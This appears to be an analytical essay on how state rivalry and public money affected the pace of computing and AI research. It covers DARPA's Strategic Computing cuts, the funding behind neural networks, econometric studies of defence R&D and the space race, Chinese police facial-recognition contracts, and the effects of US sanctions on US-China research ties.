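In December 1985 President Reagan signed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which required automatic spending cuts to balance the federal budget. He exempted his missile defence programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, so the rest of the Pentagon had to absorb its share of the cuts. The Strategic Computing money for DARPA's main computing office in 1986 fell by about a third, from $123.5 million to $83.4 million.

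Managers then had to decide what to save. Carnegie Mellon University got one experimental vehicle instead of five. Stephen Squires, who ran the work on parallel computers, cut the effort to build prototypes by less than 4 percent and the rest of his programme, including most of its software and programming tools, by 86 percent. Work on the machines continued, but people were left with few ways to use them. In 1993 congressional auditors criticised DARPA for overemphasising hardware when the software for such machines was still primitive.

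The cuts came while Japan's project was still running and the Cold War was not yet over. Domestic politics changed the level of funding even though the rivalry continued, as had happened with ARPA's AI funding in the 1970s. From 1987 Jack Schwartz, the new head of DARPA's computing office, cut AI further because he doubted that expert systems would do what their supporters claimed. DARPA gradually shifted to fast computers for scientific calculation, and Strategic Computing ended quietly in 1993. It had spent about $1 billion without producing the general machine intelligence it had promised.

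### What the programmes left behind

Supporters of these programmes can point to results that their official goals do not capture. In the United States, work on speech recognition and language met or exceeded the targets set in 1983, and DARPA contracts supported the speech company Dragon Systems from 1986. DART, a planning program, helped the US military organise transport for the 1991 Gulf War. According to some accounts, DART alone repaid everything DARPA had spent on AI over the previous 30 years, but this estimate depends on a guess about what the transport would have cost without it.

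Kahn also wanted to give researchers equipment and train their successors. His office had started MOSIS, a service that let students and academics submit chip designs electronically and receive working chips within weeks. MOSIS predated Strategic Computing, which later helped pay for it. The National Research Council credits DARPA's decades of support for AI with producing many researchers who took the field's methods to other universities and to companies. Alvey's joint projects and Japan's institute trained people in the same way.

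The case is weaker for computer networks. Kahn had helped design the methods behind the Internet and considered networking part of the initiative, but DARPA left networking out until the late 1980s. By then the National Science Foundation had taken the lead.

In *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's history, Gwern suggests that many of the initiative's goals came too early. Carnegie Mellon's self-driving vehicles support this view. The university kept improving them after DARPA cancelled the Army's vehicle, and a later model ran on a laptop that the initiative had not paid for. More money in 1985 might have brought some of this progress forward, but the cheap processors of the 1990s did not yet exist.

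### Who paid for the ideas behind present AI

The programmes of the 1980s mostly tried to build AI from rules and facts that people had written down. Present AI systems are neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting numbers called weights. In the simplest case, a network multiplies its input by one weight. If the weight is 0.5 and the input is 2, the output is 1. If the right answer is 3, the squared error is 4. Raising the weight to 0.6 gives an output of 1.2 and reduces the squared error to 3.24, so training raises the weight. A method called backpropagation calculates whether to raise or lower each weight in a large network, for all the weights at once.

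The US Navy funded Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early neural network, in the late 1950s. It also helped fund the 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams that made backpropagation widely known. The paper's other sponsor was a private foundation whose money came from the sale of the System Development Corporation, which had written SAGE's software. Cold War spending therefore supported backpropagation both directly and indirectly, although the method served no particular military purpose.

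The clearest link between neural networks and the American reply to Japan is ALVINN, a network that Dean Pomerleau built at Carnegie Mellon in the late 1980s, partly with Strategic Computing money. It learned from example images to steer one of the university's vehicles along a road. DARPA commissioned a study of neural networks in 1987 and then funded a modest programme, but this remained a small part of its work on AI. Japan had missed a similar opportunity. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima, at the laboratory of Japan's public broadcaster, published a forerunner of the networks that later recognised images, but MITI based its programme on logic programming.

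Hinton moved to the University of Toronto in 1987, partly because he did not want to depend on American military funding. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, funded mostly by governments, supported him there. In 2004, when few researchers believed in neural networks, the institute began a programme under his direction that brought scattered groups together and cost about half a million Canadian dollars a year. Yann LeCun developed image-recognising networks at AT&T, which wanted machines that could read handwriting and sold systems that read cheques. He later joined the Canadian programme, and DARPA paid for some of his work on robot vision.

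Civilian public funding for AI was also growing in the United States. According to provisional figures in AI Impacts' *Funding of AI Research*, spending by the part of the National Science Foundation that covers AI and two other fields grew by about 9 percent a year over the two decades to 2017. At that rate, it would have grown more than fivefold.

Neural networks also needed fast, cheap hardware, and people who played video games paid for most of it. Roland and Shiman quote a Westinghouse executive as saying that the electronics in games were already ahead of those in weapons around 1980. A graphics chip draws a moving scene by doing the same simple calculation for many points at once, and a neural network needs the same kind of parallel arithmetic. Nvidia began in 1993 with venture capital, and in 1996 the Japanese games company Sega gave it $5 million that it badly needed. DARPA contributed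 indirectly by helping to sponsor a Stanford project on using graphics chips for other calculations. The project's leader, Ian Buck, then joined Nvidia and worked on CUDA, the software that opened its chips to scientists in 2007.

The third ingredient was data. In 2007 Fei-Fei Li and colleagues began building ImageNet from web photographs, which tens of thousands of online workers labelled. The National Science Foundation and companies such as Google and Microsoft provided most of the funding. The categories came from WordNet, a database of English words that had received military research money. From 2010 an annual competition scored programs on images that had not been used to train them, much as DARPA had scored speech recognition.

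In 2012 Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won that competition with a neural network trained on 1.2 million images. The Toronto network's five best guesses missed the right label for 15 percent of test images, compared with 26 percent for the next best entry. Training took less than a week on two Nvidia gaming cards that had sold for about $500 each. The result persuaded much of the field to switch to neural networks.

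State rivalry explains some of the early funding for this work but very little of its final stage. Cold War budgets had paid for the perceptron, much of the early research on computer graphics, and part of the work on backpropagation and WordNet. The Toronto students who won the ImageNet competition in 2012 depended more directly on Canadian research grants, a dataset that American academics had built with civilian and company money, and chips that Nvidia had designed for games. Neither they nor Li's team, which built the dataset, was responding to a foreign AI programme. The Cold War may have made neural networks arrive sooner, but Japan's Fifth Generation project probably had little effect on the timing.

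## Statistical studies of war and defence research spending

Military money paid for core memory, early chips and much of the first AI research, but a historian who follows one programme cannot say how quickly the work would have gone without that money. Economists have tried to find out by comparing many firms, industries and places. Most study research and development together, so "research" here means both.

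### Why simple comparisons mislead

Industries that receive a lot of government research money often do a lot of private research too. The public money may cause the private research, but officials also like to fund fields that already look promising, where companies would have invested anyway.

Suppose officials expect electronics to grow and give it $10 million, while textiles get nothing. Private research spending then rises by $30 million in electronics and by $5 million in textiles. Compared with textiles, the grant seems to have brought in an extra $25 million. But if electronics firms would have added $28 million without it, the true effect is only $2 million. If officials instead rescue industries in trouble, the money will seem to achieve less than it did.

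Ideally, governments would hand out grants by lottery. They rarely do, so economists look for a substitute called an instrumental variable, a factor that changes how much public money an industry gets but has no other connection with its private research. Defence spending is a plausible candidate because it rises after an attack and falls after a peace settlement, whether or not the chemical industry, for example, is about to prosper.

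Economists then use only the part of public research spending that moves with the instrument. If a change in military priorities raises public research spending in an industry by 1.5 percent and private research spending by 0.75 percent, a 10 percent rise in public spending would bring 5 percent more private spending. The method fails if the military change also affects private research in another way, for example if companies do more research because they expect large orders for weapons.

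### American research contracts in the Second World War

In 1941 the US government set up the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which paid firms and universities to work on radar, medicines, rockets and, at first, the atomic bomb. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, collected the records of all 2,254 OSRD contracts, worth more than $9 billion in 2022 dollars. At the height of the war, the government was funding the research behind nearly one in eight US patents, almost twice the share at the peak of the Cold War.

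Gross and Sampat divided the country into clusters, each consisting of one technology in one county, and calculated what share of each cluster's patents in the 1940s came from OSRD research. They then compared patenting from 1930 to 1970 in clusters with larger and smaller shares, rather than using an instrumental variable. The two groups followed the same trend before 1940, so officials had probably not just picked places where patenting was about to surge. Officials also chose projects that could help win the war, with little thought for later commercial use. For instance, they put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets because they thought rockets would matter only in future wars.

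By 1970, the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50 percent more patents a year than clusters with no OSRD patents. The best example is Middlesex County in Massachusetts, where MIT and Harvard ran the main radar laboratories. Its patents in computing and communications rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, fell back to about their prewar level, and by 1965 had grown to more than ten times that level.

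Wartime contractors and inventions that cited wartime patents account for little of this later growth. Other firms moved their research into the funded clusters, and new firms started there. The growth was similar whether clusters received a lot of government research money after the war or only a little. But it occurred only in counties already among the top 5 percent for patenting in the 1930s, and it was about twice as large where there was a leading university. Wartime money had the most effect where skilled people were already at work, as with Colossus, which depended on the Post Office's existing laboratory.

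In 1980, counties that had produced OSRD patents in a branch of electrical manufacturing also employed roughly 90 percent more people in that branch than counties that had not. Gross and Sampat advise caution about this figure because they had no comparable prewar employment data.

These local gains are larger than the national gain, because some of the research moved from elsewhere and patenting declined after the war in lightly funded clusters. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how much faster American technology advanced overall.

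The evidence on the direction of research is stronger. Radar made up 6.6 percent of OSRD patents, compared with 0.2 percent of all US patents between 1933 and 1940. After the war, patenting in the most heavily funded technologies grew over 50 percent more in the United States than in Britain and France. Gross and Sampat compared this growth with growth in technologies that OSRD had not funded, so general war damage in Europe cannot explain the gap. Cold War orders for electronics may explain part of it. Britain and France had faced the same enemy as the United States, so a dangerous rival alone was not enough to produce the American result.

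### Defence budgets and private research

Public research spending can reduce private research spending, which economists call crowding out, or increase it, which they call crowding in. Crowding out can happen when the government hires engineers whom a company would otherwise have employed. Public money can crowd in private money by funding a laboratory that a company can also use for its own projects, by helping firms that cannot borrow enough, or through spillovers, when firms learn from research they did not pay for.

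Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, found that a 10 percent increase in government-funded research led, on average, to a 5 to 6 percent increase in privately funded research in the same industry or firm, an effect called crowding in. The 2019 working paper by Moretti and colleagues, which describes the data and methods in more detail, gave a lower main estimate of 4.3 percent. Its data cover 26 industries in 26 member countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, from 1987 to 2009, and 12,539 French firms from 1980 to 2015.

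Their instrument for the OECD countries is a prediction of how much defence research money each industry would get. They multiply a country's total defence research budget by the industry's share of defence research in the United States. Suppose aerospace gets 40 percent of American defence research and textiles get 1 percent. If Italy raises its defence research budget by €100 million, the predicted increase is €40 million for Italian aerospace and €1 million for Italian textiles. The prediction doesn't depend on how Italy divided the money among its industries, so Italian officials cannot distort it by favouring an industry with good prospects.

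A simple comparison suggested that 10 percent more public research went with only about 1.6 percent more private research. Correcting for officials' choices about which industries to support raised this estimate. Governments may therefore have tended to support struggling industries, although errors in the data could also have lowered the simple estimate.

Moretti and colleagues also tested whether companies did more research merely because they expected military orders. Neither military wages nor defence purchases other than research predicted private research, which makes that explanation less likely. The number of research workers rose roughly in line with research spending, and their average pay showed no clear increase, so the money did not simply push up salaries.

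In the international comparison, defence budgets change for a whole country at once, so the instrument becomes too weak to use if one controls for everything else that happened in that country in the same year. A tax reform or a change of government could therefore affect the result, although the estimates held up when Moretti and colleagues controlled for tax credits, business taxes and the governing party's politics. The French data avoid this problem because they allow comparisons between firms in the same country. The effect there was smaller, with a firm doing 1.2 percent more private research when it received 10 percent more public money.

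When one country's government put more money into research in an industry, companies in the same industry abroad did more research too. The effect was larger between countries whose companies patented similar technologies. Foreign companies may have learned from the research or hurried to keep up with it, but the data cannot distinguish between these explanations. More private research in one country either had no effect on research by companies abroad or slightly reduced it. Moretti and colleagues suggest that public research may have had a different effect because governments fund more basic research or require researchers to publish their findings.

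If the effect abroad comes from companies learning from the research, a government that funds research to outdo a rival also helps the rival's companies. Secrecy can limit this, but it also limits the benefit to companies at home.

### The space race

The space race is the clearest case of state rivalry causing the spending. NASA's budget rose from about 0.9 percent of federal spending in 1961 to 4.4 percent in 1966, and its contractors' workforce grew from 30,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965. But NASA had to give the work to firms that could do it quickly, and these firms might have grown anyway.

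Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, used the Soviet space programme to decide which American industries to compare, because NASA's own list of useful technologies might have reflected its judgement about which firms had the best prospects. According to their 2023 working paper, they took descriptions of Soviet space technology from declassified Central Intelligence Agency reports and searched American patents from before 1958 for the same technologies. This showed them which industries in which counties had already been working on those technologies. NASA later gave these places much more money than others. Kantor and Whalley followed manufacturing in large urban counties from 1947 to 1992.

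The favoured industries grew by 35 to 50 percent relative to others. But each dollar NASA spent added only about 30 cents to output, as Whalley explained in the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025). The working paper had put the figure at $1.60, so the exact number is uncertain. Firms hired more people and made more goods, but they did not become noticeably more productive, and neighbouring industries did not benefit. Larger gains had still not appeared by the early 1990s, more than twenty years after the first moon landing.

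Kantor thinks this is because NASA combined existing ideas. The programme "just sped up the development of those ideas", he said, without necessarily advancing knowledge. This is a substantial effect on the pace of development, even if it did little for the wider economy. Kantor also told Florida State University (2026) that the programme's geopolitical benefits were real, and these were its main purpose.

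Kantor and Whalley measured only manufacturing, which left out work at universities and NASA's own research centres that was more likely to produce new knowledge. Their results also conflict less with Gross and Sampat's than they might seem to. Patenting can increase around a laboratory without making nearby factories more productive, and wartime radar research opened a newer field than much of the engineering for Apollo.

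### Whether the effects last

Moretti and colleagues looked at private research in the year after public funding changed. Fieldhouse and Mertens followed the effects for much longer, and their results are the most serious qualification of the case for defence research. In *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023, revised in December 2025), they examined the budget histories of five large American agencies since the late 1940s. They identified major funding changes that were largely unexpected and had causes unrelated to the state of the economy, then tracked the whole business sector over the next 15 years.

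After an increase in defence research, companies spent more on research for a time, but their spending later fell back. Fieldhouse and Mertens found little evidence of lasting gains in productivity. By contrast, when non-defence research raised the government's accumulated stock of research by 1 percent, business productivity was eventually about 0.2 percent higher, with the clearest gains after 8 to 15 years. They estimate that non-defence research has had average returns of 140 to 210 percent since the Second World War.

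A likely reason for the difference is that extra defence money went mostly into developing and improving products, some of them secret, while extra civilian money paid for more basic research and more work at universities. But the defence estimates are very imprecise, and Fieldhouse and Mertens acknowledge that the benefits may take longer than 15 years to appear. Their results are weak evidence that defence research has no lasting effect, and somewhat better evidence that its effect on private research can fade.

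Their comparison of defence and non-defence research also doesn't isolate the effect of having a rival, because they count NASA as non-defence. Congress funded NASA's programme to beat the Soviet Union, and NASA received most of the extra non-defence money, so some of the high returns to non-defence research may come from research driven by rivalry. High returns from NASA would fit poorly with Kantor and Whalley's modest results, unless most of the benefit arose outside the factories they studied.

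### Open and narrowly specified contracts

The results of defence research also depend on who chooses the problem. The US Air Force gives small firms research awards through the Small Business Innovation Research programme. Traditionally, it told firms exactly what it wanted, such as an affordable, conductive coating to replace silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 it added open competitions, in which firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

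Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024) compared the two in *Opening up Military Innovation*. Three evaluators scored each proposal, and the Air Force funded those above a cutoff. Firms just above the cutoff should closely resemble firms just below it, so any later difference between them is probably due to the award. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design. The main sample contained 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won such an award before.

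| Later outcome | Effect of winning an open award | Effect of winning a conventional award |
|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside the programme | Up 11.4 percentage points | No positive effect |
| Venture capital investment | Up 12 percentage points | No positive effect |
| At least one patent | Up 8.9 percentage points | No positive effect |
| Another award from the same programme | No effect | More likely |

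Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement* reports that the difference remained large among 507 firms that had applied to both kinds of competition. Without this comparison, the firms themselves might explain the difference, because the open competitions attracted younger firms, many from places such as Silicon Valley. Conventional awards also led to more patenting when the Air Force had described the topic less narrowly. Howell and colleagues think that open awards let firms offer the military something it did not know it could use, and that investors then take the award as a sign of larger orders to come.

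These were small awards to small firms, and venture capitalists who invested in the award winners may have had less to invest in other firms. The findings may not apply to missiles or submarines, which no firm would develop for civilian customers. They are still good evidence that the same armed service, facing the same rivals in the same years, can get very different results from its money. They also agree with the history of ARPA's computing office, which had its greatest influence on commercial computing when it gave researchers the most freedom.

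Large American defence contractors have become less innovative relative to similar civilian firms. In 1976 they produced about 15 percent more innovation than those firms, measured by patents and how often later patents cited them. By 2019 they produced 15 to 40 percent less, depending on whether the measure includes companies' citations of their own patents. Military demand is therefore less likely to be the source of new technology than when the Air Force was buying the first chips.

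### Public money is not the same as rivalry

All these economists measured the effects of public spending. To estimate the effect of rivalry, one also has to know how much of that spending was a response to a rival. For example, if a country raises its defence research budget by 20 percent, and each 10 percent increase brings 5 percent more private research, private research rises by 10 percent. If half of the budget increase would have happened anyway for domestic reasons, rivalry accounts for only 5 percentage points of that rise.

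Defence budgets often change for reasons other than competition with another state. The increase in American defence research after 2001 followed a terrorist attack, and Spain's followed the election of a conservative government in 1996. Japan's satellite programme of the late 1990s, a response to North Korean missile tests, is a clearer case of rivalry. These differences matter a great deal for judging the effect of rivalry, but not for the analysis by Moretti and colleagues, which requires only that the cause of a budget change be unrelated to an industry's prospects.

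Studies of public funding also miss the effects of export bans, relaxed rules and companies' own fear of foreign competitors. They may also include too much, because if Germany funds its chemical industry and France responds by funding its own, Moretti and colleagues' estimates for Germany include the effects of the French funding.

### Applying the percentages to AI

Applying the 5 percent estimate directly to AI could be misleading. Suppose, for illustration, that a government spends $7 billion a year on AI research and companies spend $700 billion a year on AI. A 10 percent rise in public spending would be $0.7 billion. If private spending then rose by 5 percent, it would increase by $35 billion, or $50 for every extra public dollar.

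The result is so large because private spending in this example is 100 times public spending. The private money that one public dollar brings in equals the percentage effect multiplied by the ratio of private to public spending, which here is 0.5 × 700/7 = 50. The ratio was far smaller in the cases that Moretti and colleagues converted into money in 2019. The table shows this ratio, calculated from their results.

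| Case | Private rise for 10% more public money | Private spending per public dollar or euro | Extra private spending per public dollar or euro |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aerospace, 2002 | 4.3% | 1.2 | 0.54 |
| French firms, average | 1.2% | About 7 | 0.85 |
| OECD industries, average | 4.3% | About 12 | 5 |
| Illustrative sums for AI | 5% | 100 | 50 |

Even within this study, the return on a public dollar or euro varies about ninefold. ITIF (2019), an American think tank, repeated another of the study's conversions, in which about $70 billion of US defence research brought in about $71 billion of private research, or roughly one dollar for each public dollar.

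There is no evidence in the data that the percentage stays the same when private spending is a hundred times public spending. How public money crowds in private money depends on what the public money can buy. An extra $0.7 billion could equip some laboratories and train some researchers, but it is only 0.1 percent of what companies already spend in the example, and it is hard to see how it could lead them to add $35 billion. By the same arithmetic, abolishing the whole $7 billion programme would make companies cut their spending by $350 billion.

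The two sums also measure different things. Moretti and colleagues counted only research spending, both public and private, and included public money only if it went to companies. Much of companies' AI spending is capital expenditure on data centres and chips, which they use to serve paying customers as well as to train new models. If only $70 billion of the $700 billion were research, the same percentage would give $3.5 billion, or $5 for each public dollar. The definition of private spending could therefore change the answer tenfold, even if the percentage applies.

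It is safer to carry over the amounts per dollar. At 54 cents to $5 for each public dollar, an extra $0.7 billion would bring in about $0.4 billion to $3.5 billion, which is at most 0.5 percent of the $700 billion. Even this range could be too high for the largest AI companies, because public money helps a firm most when it cannot raise enough elsewhere, and these companies can usually find investors. The OECD industries could also hire more research workers without paying them much more, but few people know how to train the most capable AI models. A government that recruited them for its own projects might mostly take them away from companies.

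The percentages are more useful for small firms that make AI for the armed forces, because their ratio of private to public money is closer to the aerospace industry's.

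## Statistical studies of Chinese state contracts and US technology restrictions

A government can help companies with data as well as money. China's police hold far more video of people's faces than a private company could easily collect, and economists have studied what AI firms gain from using it. Others have studied US restrictions meant to hold back foreign firms. Their work measures state rivalry more directly than the studies of defence budgets could.

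### How police contracts supply data

A facial-recognition program learns from large numbers of faces filmed from different angles. When a Chinese police force hires a company to analyse video from its street cameras, the company gains access to the footage and can use it to train its software. The company can then adapt the software for a shop that wants to track its customers. In August 2018, for instance, a city police department in Heilongjiang Province ordered a system able to store and analyse at least 30 million facial images.

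Police work could also hold back a company's commercial products by taking up engineers' time. To find out which effect is larger, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, matched 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms to nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. About 1,100 of the firms had won at least one contract. Chinese firms have to register new software with a ministry, so Beraja and colleagues could count each firm's releases. They trained a neural network to sort the releases by intended customer.

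Firms that win police contracts may simply be better than other firms, and a contract brings money, reputation and political connections as well as data. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared police contracts with one another. They called a contract data-rich if, when the police awarded it, the area had more surveillance cameras per person than the median, and data-scarce if it had fewer. Economists call this design triple differences because it combines three comparisons: a firm before and after its first contract, firms that have a contract with firms that do not yet have one, and data-rich contracts with data-scarce ones.

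The table gives the extra products that firms had released three years after their first police contract, allowing for general trends.

| First police contract | Extra commercial products | Extra government products |
|---|---|---|
| Data-scarce | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Data-rich | 7.7 | 8.5 |
| Difference | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Difference relative to earlier output | 20% | 52% |

Firms released 5.8 extra commercial products after a data-scarce police contract, an increase that anything that comes with a police contract could explain. Firms with data-rich contracts released a further 1.9, which is the estimated effect of having more data, with a margin of error from about 0.8 to 2.9. These firms released more software for both government and commercial customers, so the extra police work did not crowd out commercial work.

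Firms that won data-rich contracts were older and better funded than the others and had already released more software. But the two groups' output had followed similar trends before the contracts. The result also held when Beraja and colleagues controlled for these characteristics, left out contracts with Beijing and Shanghai, or left out contracts from a firm's home province.

The study's main weakness is that Beraja and colleagues did not observe which videos a firm received or whether it reused them. They inferred its access from the number of cameras. A city with many cameras might also teach its supplier more because it is a more demanding customer. They controlled for the tasks described in each contract, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out. The neural network also identified the intended customer correctly only about 72 percent of the time, although stricter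 sorting gave similar results.

### Unrest at home as a reason to buy

The NSA bought fast computers to break foreign codes, but Chinese police bought facial recognition largely to watch people in China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) used a database of news reports to compare 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with police contracts in the same areas. When unrest in an area was one standard deviation higher, or about 18 events in a quarter, police purchases of facial-recognition AI were about 0.2 standard deviations higher in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, so the police seem mainly to have been reacting to it.

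Something else, such as rapid economic change, could have caused both the unrest and the purchases. Beraja and colleagues therefore used local weather as an instrumental variable, because a thunderstorm can affect whether people protest but gives the police no separate reason to buy software. This raised the estimate to nearly 0.4. But the method divides the data at random, and across 100 such divisions the median estimate was 0.24, close to the simpler result. The software also appears to have helped police limit unrest. Where police had bought one standard deviation more of it, weather that favoured protest increased unrest by about a quarter less.

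Firms whose first police contract followed a period of high unrest released about 10 more products over the next two years, roughly half of them commercial. Part of this gain might come from having any government contract in a tense area, so Beraja and colleagues compared these firms with others in similarly tense areas whose contracts came from bodies such as hospitals and schools. The extra commercial output ranged from 1.6 to 5.5 products, depending on the method, and one of the six estimates was not statistically significant. The contracts also tripled a firm's chance of starting to export, but exports were rare, with only 176 deals in total among the 7,837 firms.

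Both studies are good evidence that a state, as a customer, can influence the direction of AI research and increase commercial output at the same time, but they are not evidence that rivalry between states had these effects. The Chinese authorities would have wanted to control protests even if the United States had no AI industry. Beraja and colleagues also say they do not regard repression as the main source of Chinese progress in AI.

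### Government venture capital

Chinese central and local governments also own shares in AI firms through venture capital funds. Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, traced the investments of 1,863 such funds, which had $912 billion in total capital by mid-2023. Between 2000 and 2023 the funds invested $184 billion in 9,623 AI firms. This sum covers far more than the development of advanced AI models, because Beraja and colleagues identified AI firms by keywords in their registration records, including "big data", "robotics" and "automation". By that definition China had about 1.4 million AI firms.

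Many of the firms received both government and private venture capital, and in about 71 percent of these cases the government money came first. Private investors were more likely to follow when a government fund had chosen the firm itself instead of investing through another fund, especially if the firm had released little software. Beraja and colleagues suggest that investors take the government's choice as a sign that future policy will suit the firm, which would be a form of crowding in. But the order of investment is weak evidence of crowding in, since government funds may invest earlier in firms that private investors would have backed anyway.

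The firms' growth is also hard to interpret. Government-backed firms increased their software output by about 500 percent after the investment, faster than privately backed firms did, but the privately backed firms had started with about three times as much software and still had more at the end. For example, a firm that goes from one product to six grows by 500 percent, but it adds fewer than half as many products as a firm that grows by 400 percent, from three to fifteen.

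China set up its government venture capital funds partly to lead the world in AI, so rivalry with other states probably contributed, but domestic reasons seem at least as important. *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* (Cheng, Xu and Yang, 2026) links the funds' rapid growth since 2014 to a reform of China's budget law. Local officials also competed with one another to set up funds, and poorer provinces had more government funds relative to their number of AI firms.

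The timing of new government funds does not fit rivalry with the United States well either. Chinese governments created an average of 238 funds a year from 2013 to 2018 but only 115 a year from 2019, just as the United States was tightening its restrictions. Beraja and colleagues attribute the fall to a slower economy and stricter rules for the funds. But the amount that government funds invested in AI kept growing, so officials may have given AI priority even while setting up fewer funds.

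### Whether the data effect extends to language models

Police video was valuable to facial-recognition firms because they had no good private substitute for it. Language models learn mostly from public text, which a company can collect without a government contract. In the formal model from Beraja and colleagues' study of police contracts, access to government data may not increase a firm's commercial output at all if the firm can easily replace that data with private data.

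Government data could enlarge a facial recognition firm's dataset far more than a language model developer's. For example, a firm with 1 million facial images that gained access to 30 million more would have 31 times as many. If a company had collected 10 trillion words of public text and a government gave it an archive of 100 billion words, its collection would grow by only 1 percent. The archive would matter more if it covered a subject that was rare in public text, but then it would probably improve the model mainly on that subject.

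Secrecy also limits reuse. An intelligence agency could let a company train a model on classified reports, but the company could not safely sell that model to the public, because language models sometimes repeat passages from their training data. A facial-recognition program reveals much less about the street videos it was trained on.

Government data could still help with specialised AI. Beraja and colleagues mention satellite images and health records, citing a contract between Britain's National Health Service and Amazon. The federal datasets covered by the Genesis Mission order could be similarly useful. Government data probably helps general-purpose language models much less than it helped facial recognition. If states influence how fast these models develop, they are more likely to do so through chips, electricity or regulation.

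### What US restrictions did to Chinese firms

The US government can restrict American firms from supplying technology to a foreign company by adding that company to its Entity List, as it did with the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei in May 2019. Researchers can use such measures to study rivalry itself, because the government imposes them to weaken a competitor.

A World Bank study by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), in *Technological Decoupling*, found that US sanctions led targeted Chinese firms to produce fewer and lower-quality patents, mainly because these firms worked less with American inventors. The effect was smaller for firms that already held many patents and for firms in fields where China was technologically close to the United States. Sanctions on particular fields also reduced patenting by American firms with Chinese collaborators.

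Han, Jiang and Mei (2026), in *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling*, also found that sanctioned firms and the firms that depended on their technology became less innovative and earned lower profits. But upstream firms, whose technology the sanctioned sectors used, became more productive and did more original research. This may be because Chinese companies that had lost access to American technology looked for replacements at home, which gave domestic developers new customers.

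A small increase in research across many upstream firms could offset a large loss at a few sanctioned firms. For illustration, suppose the sanctioned firms did 100 units of research and lost 20. Upstream firms doing 300 units would need to do only about 7 percent more to make up the difference. Han and colleagues warn that sanctions may affect a country's technology very differently from how their designers intended.

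The two studies differ on how much the United States was harmed. Cao and colleagues found that American firms with Chinese partners lost patents, whereas Han and colleagues found that American firms were hardly affected when their field became less connected to China's. Both findings could be right, because most American firms have no Chinese research partner, and an average across all American firms would hide the losses of the few with one.

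Rivalry therefore slowed research at the firms that the United States targeted, contrary to the usual claim that competition between states drives technology. The upstream firms fit that claim better, but their response seems to have changed the direction of research, towards Chinese substitutes, at least as much as its pace.

### Whether American and Chinese research is separating

If rivalry between China and the United States were splitting research in two, inventors in each country should be making less use of the other's work. Han and colleagues measured this with patent citations from 2000 to 2021. They scored each country by how often its patents cited the other country's patents relative to its own. Scores of 0 for both countries would mean complete separation, and scores of 1 would mean complete integration. The country with the higher score depends more on the other.

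Suppose Chinese patents cite American ones 0.6 times as often as Chinese ones, and American patents cite Chinese ones 0.2 times as often as American ones. The average of the two scores and the gap between them are both 0.4, with China the more dependent. If China's score later falls to 0.5 and the American score rises to 0.4, the average rises to 0.45 and the gap falls to 0.1. The two countries are then more integrated, although China depends less on the United States.

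Han and colleagues found that integration between US and Chinese technology increased steadily from 2000, while China's dependence on US technology peaked around 2009 and then declined. Chinese firms in less integrated fields produced more patents but were less profitable and less productive, probably because some were reinventing things that already existed abroad. Measured by patent counts alone, this separation would have looked like a success.

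For *AI Patents in the United States and China*, Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026) had to identify AI patents themselves, because neither country's patent office officially classifies them. The US office's dataset relies on a program that finds fewer than 40 percent of AI patents, and about 60 percent of the patents it selects are not about AI. Fang and colleagues trained a language model that finds 91 percent of AI patents, and 97 percent of the patents it selects are about AI. With it they identified 876,668 American AI patents granted from 1976 to 2023 and 651,630 Chinese ones granted from 2010 to 2023.

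Stanford University's centre on the Chinese economy (SCCEI) summarises the results of Fang and colleagues in *China Leads the World in AI Patents*. China granted 183,302 AI patents in 2023, nearly four times the 48,197 granted in the United States. But AI made up about a fifth of all patents in both countries, so much of China's lead came from granting more patents of every kind. Cross-border citations had increased since 2005, and Chinese AI inventors cited American patents far more intensively than Americans cited Chinese ones. Fang and colleagues conclude there is "little evidence of technological decoupling in AI".

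Their picture of Chinese reliance on American work appears to conflict with Han and colleagues' finding that dependence declined. But Han and colleagues covered all technologies, and Chinese inventors may have remained more dependent in AI than in other fields. Dependence can also fall for years and still be considerable if it started high.

*US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, by the Australian think tank ASPI, examined more than 7 million papers on 74 critical technologies and found, by contrast, that joint work between American and Chinese researchers peaked in 2019. Americans took part in nearly half of China's international collaborations in 2016 but just over a quarter by 2024. The United States was still China's largest research partner.

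ASPI also calculated collaboration relative to the size of each country's research, dividing joint work by the square root of the product of the two countries' outputs. If the United States produces 100 papers, China 25 and the two together 10, the result is 10/√(100 × 25) = 0.2. If China's output then grows to 100 and joint work stays at 10, the result falls to 0.1 even though no partnership has ended. By this measure, collaboration is falling back to its 2005 level. China's growth explains only part of that fall, because the amount of joint work has also declined since 2019.

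The downturn began around when US policy became stricter. The Justice Department's China Initiative, for example, was meant to catch spies but mainly prosecuted academics who had not disclosed ties to Chinese institutions. ASPI attributes the downturn to such policies. From 2020, the pandemic also kept researchers apart, so timing alone cannot establish how much the policies contributed.

Citations and collaboration can move in opposite directions because anyone can read a published patent, but joint research requires people who are willing and allowed to work together. Rivalry seems to have reduced collaboration between Chinese and American researchers before it reduced their use of each other's ideas. Less collaboration may still affect the pace of research, since Cao and colleagues found that sanctions harmed Chinese innovation mainly through the loss of American collaborators.

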